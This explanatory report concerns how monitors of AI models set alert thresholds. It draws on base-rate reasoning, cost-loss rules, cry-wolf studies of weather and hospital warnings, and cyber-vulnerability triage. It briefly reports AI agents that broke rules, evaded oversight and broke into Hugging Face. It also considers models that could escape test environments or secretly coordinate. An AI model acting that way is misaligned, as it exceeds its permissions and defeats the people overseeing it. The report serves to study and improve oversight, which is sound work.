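Precision also depends on the base rate, which the monitor doesn't control. If 100 of the 1,000 signals were real, the first rule would produce 90 true alerts and about 45 false ones, a precision of 67%. A monitor with low precision may therefore have good methods but be looking for a rare danger.

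HIV screening ran into this problem. Swets and colleagues describe a workforce in which about 3 in 1,000 employees carried the virus. Only 13% of those who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test would have been infected. Manufacturers had chosen the tests' thresholds for screening donated blood, and they left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, in groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. Setting an AI monitor's threshold using tests designed to provoke bad behavior, then applying it to ordinary use, would repeat this mistake.

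Real base rates for AI incidents can be much lower than 1%. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 test runs in July, according to a passage from the company's report that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. That is about one run in 23,500. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 7,000 harmless runs along with those six. Even if it caught all six, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.004% for half of its flags to be right.

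A monitor can improve on both invented rules by checking twice. Suppose a second team examines the 59 signals that the first rule flagged, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as that rule. The second team would flag about 8 of the 9 real dangers and only 2 or 3 of the 50 harmless signals, for a precision of 77%. This assumes that the two teams make different mistakes. If both read the same incomplete transcript, the second check may add very little.

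No threshold helps with evidence that nobody examines, such as the transcripts that Anthropic overlooked in its first search.

### When an alert is worth its cost

A precision of 15% might be perfectly acceptable if people can respond cheaply and the danger is grave. Weather forecasters use a simple rule to make this judgment, which *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasts, traces back to 1922. Let C be the cost of responding to an alert, L the loss that the response prevents and p the probability that the danger is real. If the monitor issues an alert, the audience pays C whether or not the danger is real. If the monitor stays silent, the audience loses L with probability p, which is an average loss of pL. The alert is worth its cost when pL is greater than C, or:

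p > C/L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. C/L is therefore 0.1, and the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could be false even if he did his job properly, but the villagers in the fable stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

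Researchers still derive thresholds from costs in this way. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which is about teams that sort an organization's security alerts, treats a missed attack as ten times as costly as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9%. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) recommends acting while the risk of failure is still fairly low, because a failed bridge usually costs far more than a closed one. It notes that the threshold would differ in a region with different costs.

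### Adding the cost to credibility

The simple rule ignores how each alert affects later ones. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) points out that a false alarm can weaken the response to the next alert, and that a miss also reduces trust in a warning system. Let R be the future harm caused by a monitor's loss of credibility after a false alarm, and M the corresponding harm after a miss.

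An alert now costs C if the danger is real and C + R if it isn't, which averages C + (1 − p)R. Silence costs L + M if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, which averages p(L + M). The alert is worth its cost when:

p > (C + R)/(L + R + M)

With the invented values C = 1, L = 20, R = 4 and M = 6, the simple rule gives a threshold of 5%. Adding R raises it to 21%, because false alarms now do more harm. Adding M then lowers it to 17%, because staying silent now does more harm too.

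Suppose one false alarm lowers the audience's response by two percentage points for a year, and ten dangers arise in that year, each with a preventable loss of 20. The expected extra loss, R, is then 0.02 × 10 × 20 = 4. An M of 6 corresponds to a fall of three points. If only one more danger were coming, R would be 0.4, M would be 0.6 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. A monitor therefore has most reason to protect its credibility when it expects to need it again soon.

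The table applies these costs to the invented year of 1,000 signals.

| Rule | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Total cost, C and L only | Total cost with R and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (90% hits, 5% false alarms) | 9 | about 50 | 1 | 15% | 79 | 283 |
| Strict (60% hits, 0.5% false alarms) | 6 | about 5 | 4 | 55% | 91 | 135 |
| Lenient, then a second check | about 8 | 2 or 3 | about 2 | 77% | 49 | 70 |
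| Never issue an alert | 0 | 0 | 10 | n/a | 200 | 260 |

If only C and L count, the lenient rule does better than the strict one. Once credibility also counts, the lenient rule does worse than never issuing an alert, even though it catches nine dangers out of ten. If each false alarm lowers the audience's willingness to respond by two percentage points, the rule's 50 false alarms would reduce it to zero.

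The second check does best on both measures, but the table leaves out what the check costs and how long it takes. Delay matters because L includes only the loss that people can still prevent, which shrinks as they wait. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) therefore weighs the rate of false alerts against lead time, the time people have to act after a warning.

In other models too, lost trust raises the best threshold. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) simulates flood warnings whose false alarms cause no direct loss. The best threshold is still fairly high, because false alarms reduce trust and leave people less prepared for later floods. Roulston and Smith assume that people comply more often when a forecaster warns only at high probabilities. For a C/L of 1% and an audience moderately intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold in their model is about 30%. *False Alarms,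 Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that tornadoes kill more people in areas with more false alarms, so R may be large in practice.

But raising the threshold doesn't always help much. Roulston and Smith find that it saves less than 5% when high-probability forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms. Such an audience responds only to near-certain forecasts, which the forecaster can seldom make. Both conditions may well apply to AI monitoring.

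A monitor can also express the threshold as how many times likelier the evidence must be if the danger is real than if it isn't. With a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 17%, the evidence must be at least 20 times as likely. With a base rate of 10% and the same threshold, slightly less than twice as likely is enough. A transcript that justifies an alert about a kind of model that is often dangerous could therefore fall far short for a kind that rarely is.

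### Where AI strains the rule

The formula needs a value for p, and nobody has a reliable one for AI. Even in mature engineering, the estimate depends on what the analyst counts. In 1990 Paté-Cornell told NASA that the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles created a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight of losing the vehicle. She counted poorly bonded tiles as warning signs. A contractor later counted only tiles that had come off in flight, which had happened once in 68 flights, and estimated the risk at 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate rose to about 1 in 1,000. An AI analyst can likewise count only successful break-ins or include the rule-breaking that came before them.

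Hit rates are also hard to measure, because measuring them requires knowing which cases were dangerous. Inspectors can destroy a metal specimen to find out whether it was cracked, but no one has an equally conclusive way to establish that a model would have caused a disaster.

However, a monitor may not need a precise p. If its analysts' estimates range from 30% to 80%, they all exceed a threshold of 17%, and the monitor can issue the alert without settling the disagreement. If the estimates range from 2% to 40%, the monitor should probably gather evidence to narrow the range.

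An alert needs to name a danger specific enough that a reviewer could find it absent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models the warnings before Pearl Harbor, assumes that a crisis will come eventually. Under that assumption no alert is false, "only premature." Someone convinced that AI will inevitably escape control could defend every alert in the same way, and no reviewer could find a false alarm. A reviewer can, however, check an alert that a particular model can break out of a particular kind of test environment.

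Losses from AI may have no obvious upper limit, which can make the formula unusable. If L rises from 20 to 2,000 while the other values stay the same, the threshold falls from 17% to 0.25%. The average signal in the invented year has a 1% chance of being real, which is above the new threshold, so the monitor would issue an alert about almost every signal unless it found strong evidence of safety.

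This result depends on R and M staying fixed while L grows. If later dangers are just as large, the credibility a monitor needs to warn about them becomes more valuable too. If R and M grow in proportion to L, the threshold never falls below about 13%, however large the loss. But a monitor that believes it is facing the worst danger it will ever see has little reason to save its credibility for later, so in that case the very low threshold is right.

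L also has to reflect how well the response works. If customers incur C by stopping their use of a model, but this prevents the loss only one time in ten, L falls from 20 to 2, and even the simple rule gives a threshold of 50%. Monitors should therefore require stronger evidence before issuing an alert when the response it asks for is unlikely to work.

The formula adds up costs and losses as if one person bore them all. This was nearly true when Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens, since the users who did so were protecting their own accounts. It is much less true of an alert that leads customers to drop a model, because the developer and its customers bear the cost of the response while strangers may receive most of the protection. The 2018 Pearl Harbor paper notes that an analyst who could issue an alert at no cost would have an incentive to do so at once and ignore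 the possibility of error. A monitor that bears none of C has some of this incentive, while a developer that would bear little of L has an incentive to hold back.

Costs differ even within one audience. If L is 20, a company that can switch to another model at a cost of 1 should act once the probability reaches 5%, while a company that would have to spend 10 should wait until it reaches 50%. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no warning makes assumptions about users' costs and tolerance for false alarms. If the forecaster publishes the probability instead, users can apply their own thresholds.

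The invented year also treats the signals as independent, which AI incidents often aren't. Of the six runs in Anthropic's first three incidents, four affected the same organization. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that all four incidents, including the one from January, happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Ten real dangers in a year might therefore be one flaw that appears ten times. A detector with an average hit rate of 90% may catch all ten, or none if it can't detect that flaw. The first true alert would also be much more useful than the tenth, because it could lead someone to fix the common cause.

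### The precautionary argument

If p is unknown and the loss could be irreversible, a monitor might reasonably issue alerts early instead of attempting a precise calculation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a related argument about a hypothetical US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. Capabilities can appear without warning, and a model could cause a catastrophe during training. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants technical staff to report worrying capabilities well before the risk becomes unacceptable, and wants the project to set these reporting thresholds very conservatively while the science of testing models is young.

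False alarms can also do harm. Paté-Cornell gives the example of a false warning of a terrorist attack, which could cause a mass evacuation in which people get hurt. A false alert about an AI model could lead companies to switch it off while they were using it to find and fix security flaws, which would give attackers longer to exploit those flaws. Because both issuing an alert and withholding one carry risks, a preference for caution isn't enough to decide between them.

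Setting a very low threshold can also be self-defeating. Swets and colleagues note that cracks in airplane wings are so rare that a lenient threshold for detecting them tends to produce an unworkable number of false alarms, even though leniency seems justified when passengers' lives are weighed against money. In Roulston and Smith's model, a forecaster who warns all the time gets no compliance.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify who receives the warning. Hastings-Woodhouse writes about reports from technical staff to their leaders and auditors, whose job is to read them. For those readers C is small, and R is probably small too. OpenAI's new rule of pausing quickly after its most severe internal alerts makes sense for the same reason. A public alert needs a higher threshold because many more people have to do much more in response.

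Private reporting works only if the report reaches someone who acts on it, and what OpenAI's team noticed in May apparently did not reach such a person. When a monitor has warned a developer privately and nothing has happened, a public alert may be the only remaining way to prevent the loss. The alert is then more valuable, which justifies issuing it at a lower probability than before.

### Estimating the probability with Bayesian networks

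*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate p for one kind of danger. It first reviews the cyber thresholds in AI companies' own safety frameworks. Most of these depend on whether a model has a certain capability, and many use undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant." A few include numbers. The AI company Magic sets one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker would have to spend to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. But the frameworks generally don't estimate how likely harm is.

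Jackson and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by arrows that show which influence which. Each variable has several possible states, such as low, medium and high, and the probability of each state depends on the states of the variables that influence it. When new evidence changes one variable, software recalculates the others. Risk analysts already use these networks for rare events with little data, including ship collisions and chain-reaction accidents at industrial plants.

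Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their worked example, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information or money. One node in their network represents how well AI writes and another how well email filters work. The network combines these with other nodes to estimate the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. They use the example to illustrate the method and don't derive a definitive threshold from it.

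The inputs would come from model tests, reports on attackers' activity, records of past attacks, studies of employee behavior and expert judgment. Where data are scarce, analysts would treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a small data set, whose size would depend on the expert's confidence. They would then revise the estimate as field data arrived.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in each of these sources. Capability tests usually show only the minimum that a model can do. Industry reports may exaggerate a threat because their publishers sell protection against it. Records of past attacks often can't isolate AI's contribution. For example, phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, but that doesn't show how many of the additional attacks AI made possible. Experts often disagree about how severe these threats are. There is also no standard method for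 turning a test score into a probability, and no record of intolerable outcomes to check the network's answers against.

A network with weak inputs can still help a monitor decide what to investigate. Analysts can vary one disputed input at a time and see whether p crosses the threshold. They can stop arguing about an input if no plausible value makes p cross, and if a small change does, they know to test that input next.

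The network can't determine where to set the threshold, however. Jackson and colleagues think society should decide what counts as intolerable risk, and they note that the companies and governments controlling AI cyber risks are not the people most exposed to them. They chose cybersecurity partly because it has unusually good data. A monitor estimating the danger from agents that secretly coordinate would have only a few months of incidents to work from, and most of the numbers in its network would be experts' guesses.

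## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

The credibility cost R in the previous section depends on the cry-wolf effect, which is a fall in people's response to warnings caused by earlier false alarms. This is a causal claim, meaning that people would respond more to today's warning if the earlier ones had been right. But people also ignore warnings for other reasons. They may think their house is safe, distrust the agency regardless of its record, or get so many alerts, including true ones, that they stop reading them. To isolate the cry-wolf effect, researchers have to compare people who are similar except in their experience of false alarms.

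In the laboratory experiments behind his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it and then threatened them with another. The volunteers generally showed less fear the second time, as measured by heart rate and other physical signs. But someone who feels less afraid may still take shelter, so the experiments did not show whether false alarms change what people do.

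### Hurricanes and tornadoes

In 1996 South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reported on interviews with 271 people outside grocery and discount stores in two South Carolina towns, which began less than two weeks after Fran. It found that 42% of residents had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times. Only a few of those who said they would stay next time blamed the earlier false alarms, while the largest group thought their homes were safe.

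Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role. However, Fran was the stronger storm, so more people might have left for Fran if Bertha had hit South Carolina. When Dow's team asked residents for the most reliable source of information, 15–18% named the Weather Channel and 6–8% named the governor's office. Among people whose next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. Dow described this as a significant loss of credibility for public officials, although the team had no interviews from before Bertha for comparison.

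These residents could stop relying on officials and still protect themselves, because they could follow the storm's track on television. Few people who hear an alert about an AI model can check it independently, so if they stop believing the monitor, they may have no other source.

Tornadoes give researchers many more false alarms to study, since about three in four US tornado warnings are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. They estimated that otherwise similar tornadoes kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the ratio is one standard deviation higher. This effect was about as large as that of warning time. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not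 reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how anyone responded to a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people to ask how they had responded, within about a month of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with an estimated 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of the link, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it. Only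 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

A larger study found no such link. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four online surveys of 4,162 adults across 12 southeastern states in 2016. The false-alarm ratio in a respondent's county averaged about 87%, and it did not predict whether people reported acting on a tornado warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting, with odds just under 1% higher for each percentage point in the ratio they perceived. This looks like the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, though acting on warnings may itself make false alarms seem more common, because someone who takes shelter is more likely to notice that no tornado came.

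The data also made an effect hard to detect. The average respondent's county had received only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one or two chance outcomes could noticeably change its false-alarm ratio. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, so the surveys had few people from places with accurate warnings to compare with everyone else.

### A laboratory test with money at stake

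An experimenter can change the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. For *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) asked 388 psychology students to play the manager of a road maintenance company, and analyzed the decisions of 354. On each of 60 simulated nights, each student decided whether to spend $1,000 of the company's money salting the roads. If the student didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, the company lost $5,000. Students who managed the budget well won a few real dollars.

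Most students received advice from a computer program, which LeClerc set to recommend salt when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Given the costs, 20% was the best threshold. The students rated how much they trusted the forecasts, and LeClerc calculated a compliance score by comparing their decisions with those of students who received no advice. A score of 1.00 meant the advice had made no difference.

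| Chance of freezing at which the program recommended salt | Share of recommendations that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The group with the most false alarms trusted the forecasts least and made the worst decisions. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% improved compliance, but raising it again to 30% made no significant difference. At 40% the students trusted the forecasts just as much, but the advice no longer influenced them, probably because the program had given no warning on 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A monitor that issued alerts only when the danger was nearly certain could likewise be trusted but have little influence.

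LeClerc also told some students the probability of freezing along with the advice. At the 20% threshold, this raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved the students' decisions, although the program gave the same number of false alarms. Adding the probability therefore helped more than cutting the number of false alarms.

Lim and colleagues list the journal version of this experiment, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), among studies suggesting no effect. That fits the comparison between the 20% and 30% thresholds but not the whole experiment, because the group with the most false alarms did significantly worse on nearly every measure. The shares of false alarms also ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show how students would have treated a program that was wrong one time in ten, or nine times in ten.

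### Why the studies disagree

People are poor judges of how often warnings are false. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, and 65% answered 1 or 2, even though more than half of the warnings in most of those areas were false. In the southeastern surveys, people estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false, when the actual figure was about 87%, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual rates in their own counties. A study based on the actual number of false alarms can therefore easily reach a different result from one based on people's perceptions of them.

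Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false alarm ratio predicted behavior but the perceived ratio did not, and they accept that part of the causal explanation is missing. People might pick up habits from neighbors who have stopped sheltering, without forming a view of how accurate the warnings are. Or counties with many false alarms might differ in some other way that the analysis missed.

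Studies also differ in whether they measure actions or intentions. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought the warning system was less accurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado warning. Perceptions of accuracy depended partly on the errors people had actually experienced. This supports the cry-wolf effect as an account of trust, but the study did not observe how people responded to real warnings.

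In the southeastern surveys, by contrast, 58% of people said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. People tend to predict that they will behave sensibly, so even sincere answers may not match what they would do.

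The reason for a false alarm may also matter. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm", 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that no one should have issued, and a few of them spoke of being lied to. Residents get little help telling these cases apart, because the National Weather Service has no system for informing the public that a warning was false, or why.

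A warning can be justified even if it turns out to be false. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* cites the evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976–77. No major eruption followed, but later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. By contrast, the failures to warn of eruptions at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism.

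UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about their warnings because openness can reduce skepticism. The advice is sensible, but the studies above don't test it directly. None of them compared how people responded to the next warning depending on whether a false alarm had been explained to them. LeClerc's experiment comes closest, since a student who had seen "30% chance of freezing" could understand why a warm night didn't make the advice wrong. In other laboratory experiments, most people stopped responding to many alarms when half or fewer were valid, but they did so far less when they could check whether an alarm was valid.

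An AI monitor could apply this by publishing the evidence behind each alert and, if the alert proves false, explaining why. It couldn't calculate R, the harm from one additional false alarm, from these studies because they compare places or groups with more and fewer false alarms. The evidence gives the monitor reason to expect some loss of credibility, especially if it is often wrong, but not the sudden collapse in Aesop's fable.

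### When nothing happens after a warning

A warning can be correct even when the people who heard it were unharmed. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave about 10 meters high. The storm was extreme, but flooding and damage on any stretch of coast also depended on the tide and the shape of the shoreline, so someone whose street stayed dry might easily remember the warning as a false alarm.

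A warning may also seem false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate-Informed Early Warning*, a review of warning systems for diseases such as dengue, notes that when prevention works, the public sees no outbreak and may come to doubt the warning.

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the best-known example, but it is hard to judge. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for years, governments spent heavily, and a UN-backed center shared advice among countries. Some people expected planes to crash and power grids to fail. January 1, 2000 passed with only minor failures, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a false alarm.

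The Y2K flaw was real. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, and some of the errors they missed later caused trouble. In Sheffield, England, for example, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave some of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

It is less clear that the Y2K repairs prevented a catastrophe. Countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less on repairs and also had few serious problems, which suggests that the worst predictions were exaggerated. Those countries may, however, have had fewer vulnerable systems or benefited from software that companies had repaired elsewhere. Although the warning that programs would fail was true, the prediction that societies would break down was probably false, at least by the last months of 1999.

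Reviewers of an AI alert should make the same distinction. Suppose a monitor warns that a model can break out of a common type of test environment and could use this ability to attack hospitals, and the developer then repairs the environment. A reviewer can still test whether the model could break out if the developer has kept copies of the model and the old environment, so the monitor should ask the developer to keep them when it issues the alert. It is much harder to establish whether the model would have attacked a hospital, and the monitor shouldn't take credit for preventing an attack just because none occurred.

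Finally, the danger may not have arrived yet. A tornado warning expires within hours, and anyone can then see whether a tornado formed. A warning without an expiry date has no set time at which people can judge it, so its author can never get credit for being right on time.

### Have people who warn about AI cried wolf?

At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount warnings of AI catastrophe because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world." The investor Sarah Guo said at the same event that people had also once thought trains and electricity would end the world.

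Guo's comparison of AI to railways and electricity is weak. Some Victorian doctors feared that rail travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after a series of deaths in the 1880s. Both fears were about local harm, and the fear of the wires was reasonable. Unlike AI, neither technology had leading experts warning that it might kill everyone.

Roose's charge is more serious, and its strongest version holds even if nobody made a false prediction. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, and far more capable models are now in everyday use. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Developers carried on, and the disasters the signers feared did not follow. Also in 2023, The Future Society, a policy group, proposed strict rules for a class of models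 it thought could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. The class started at 10^23 computing operations, which publicly available models had already exceeded.

If people warn of danger at each new level of capability and never say what would prove them wrong, their warnings can't help anyone tell a dangerous model from a safe one, so a reasonable listener would stop acting on the warnings.

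Defenders reply that few credible people have made specific, dated predictions of AI catastrophe that later proved false, and that critics who make the charge rarely cite one. OpenAI worried that GPT-2 could be used for misinformation and similar purposes, not that it would cause a catastrophe. The 2023 letter called for a pause without predicting a disaster by a particular date. A proposal to regulate models above a certain size is a precaution and doesn't assume that every larger model would cause harm. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent scientists to give warnings, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would emerge within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved false before 2043.

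The reply convincingly answers the charge of failed predictions. Even a run of warnings followed by nothing wouldn't prove that the people who gave them judged badly, because an unlikely danger can justify a warning if it is grave enough.

But the reply doesn't address the complaint that many AI warnings can't be tested. Listeners had no way to find out whether the former Google DeepMind engineer's warning about humanity's eradication, for example, was wrong. Hinton's forecast can be checked, but not for many years. Proposals with very low thresholds also do some damage to credibility, even though they aren't predictions, because the public sees experts treating a model as dangerous and then sees people using it for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

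Warnings about smaller dangers can be checked much sooner, and some have come true. Evaluators had reported for years that models might break rules and evade oversight to finish a task, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents did both when they broke into Hugging Face. This gives people who warn about AI a record others can examine, which predictions of extinction can't provide, but it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is coming.

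Weather research makes it plausible that, as Roose claims, people are discounting new AI warnings because of the old ones. It doesn't establish this, since people might discount the warnings because the danger sounds far-fetched or because they find AI useful. Nor can weather research test Roose's other claim, that the past AI warnings were false. That would require collecting the warnings, noting the date and probability each one gave, and comparing them with what happened.

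The research also suggests that a good record may not be enough to convince people that false alarms are rare. In the study by Trainor and colleagues, people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer. Once the analysis took trust into account, the actual number of false alarms made no significant difference to how common people thought they were. If AI is similar, people who already distrust those giving the warnings will remember many false alarms, however few there have been.

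An independent monitor could also lose credibility because of false alarms that others issued. The National Weather Service largely avoids this problem because it issues the country's official tornado warnings, and people mostly judge those warnings by its own record. By contrast, anyone can issue a warning about AI, and the public may not distinguish a monitor's tested finding from an activist's post.

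Researchers could measure this loss with an experiment like LeClerc's. They could show some participants a series of failed AI warnings from one organization, then give everyone a new alert from a different organization and compare how many in each group act on it.

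## Alert fatigue and the sorting of cyber advisories

Alert fatigue is a drop in attention caused by the number of alerts, whether or not they are true. A monitor that was always right would never cause a cry-wolf effect, but it could still exhaust its audience, because true alerts also take time to read and act on.

In 2009 a subway train in Washington, DC, hit a stopped train that the automatic control system had failed to detect, and nine people died. The system generated alerts about the kind of track-circuit fault that caused the crash, but dispatchers were getting about 8,000 of them a week. US investigators concluded that this volume would have "thoroughly desensitized" the dispatchers.

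### Hospital alarms and drug warnings

Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors generated more than 2.5 million alarms. About 380,000 of these made a sound, or 187 a day for each bed. The researchers checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. A nurse who ignored an alarm on these wards might have been overloaded (alert fatigue) or might have learned that most alarms were false (the cry-wolf effect), and the figures don't distinguish between the two. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths between 2005 and 2008.

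Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of these warnings and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Overriding a warning can be the right decision. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 warnings to doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode 53% of the warnings, and the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate.

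Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) came closer to isolating the effect of volume. Among 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders probably involve sicker patients and busier doctors, but the results fit the idea that people ration their attention.

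One cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms from nearly 90,000 a week to about 10,000 by changing its monitor settings. The drop alone doesn't show whether nurses responded better to the remaining alarms.

Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared how doctors responded to warnings at two hospitals that used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. One hospital interrupted doctors for every combination, while the other sorted the warnings by severity and showed the mildest without interrupting. Doctors at the second hospital accepted 29% of the moderately severe warnings, compared with 10% at the first. They also accepted all of the most severe warnings, compared with 34%, but only because the software wouldn't let them continue until they had dropped one of the drugs. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that people pay more attention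 to serious warnings when minor ones stop interrupting them.

### Four filters for software flaws

Cybersecurity agencies and companies face many more alerts than any one team can read, and they sort them in stages.

The first stage is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number, however dangerous or harmless the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 106,057 new entries from January to November 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. November alone had 17,223, or more than 570 a day.

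The second stage is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It reflects factors such as how complex an attack would be and what access the attacker would need first. Scores of 7 or more count as high or critical. About half of the 2026 entries reached that level, up from 41% in 2025, so this filter now removes a smaller share of a much larger number of entries.

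Severity is a poor guide to what attackers will do. The third stage, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), therefore estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, written by the system's developers when that version came out in March 2025, compares EPSS with CVSS. A team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have fixed 51% of all flaws. It would have covered 75% of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit, but only 6% of its fixes would have been for exploited flaws. With EPSS, a team could have covered about the same share by fixing 6% of all flaws, and 47% of its fixes would have been for exploited ones. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes a newer version, which went live in June 2026 and ranks flaws more accurately.

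The fourth stage is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has kept since 2021. CISA adds a flaw "based on evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2026), and each entry has a date by which federal civilian agencies must fix the flaw. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions between January 1 and November 27, compared with 245 in all of 2025. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counted 1,814 flaws in the whole catalog in early December.

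| Filter | What passes | How many pass | How well it predicts exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Any publicly disclosed flaw | 106,057 in January–November 2026 | It makes no prediction |
| CVSS | Flaws scoring 7 or more | 53,500 of those | 6% exploited within 30 days; covers 75% of exploited flaws (2025 test) |
| EPSS | Flaws above a chosen probability | 6% of all flaws, at about the same coverage as CVSS | 47% exploited within 30 days (2025 test) |
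| KEV | Flaws with evidence of exploitation | 324 added by November 27, 2026, including some older flaws | It records exploitation instead of predicting it |

### One flaw, followed through all four

CVE-2025-68613 is a flaw in the automation software n8n that let a logged-in user run code on the server. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) traces the flaw's scores after its publication on December 19, 2025. A week later, it had a CVSS severity score of 9.9 and an EPSS exploitation probability of 3.5%. Either number put it in the top 5% of recent flaws. The 3.5% ranked that high because EPSS gives most flaws a very low probability.

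After 30 days the two systems disagreed. The flaw's EPSS probability had risen to 64%, but the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had given it its own severity score of 8.8, which took it out of the top 5% by CVSS. A team sorting by severity would have dropped the flaw while the danger was growing. CISA added it to KEV on March 11, 2026, 82 days after publication. A team that waited for KEV would have started at least 52 days after the flaw's EPSS probability passed 50%, and attackers may have been using the flaw for some of that time.

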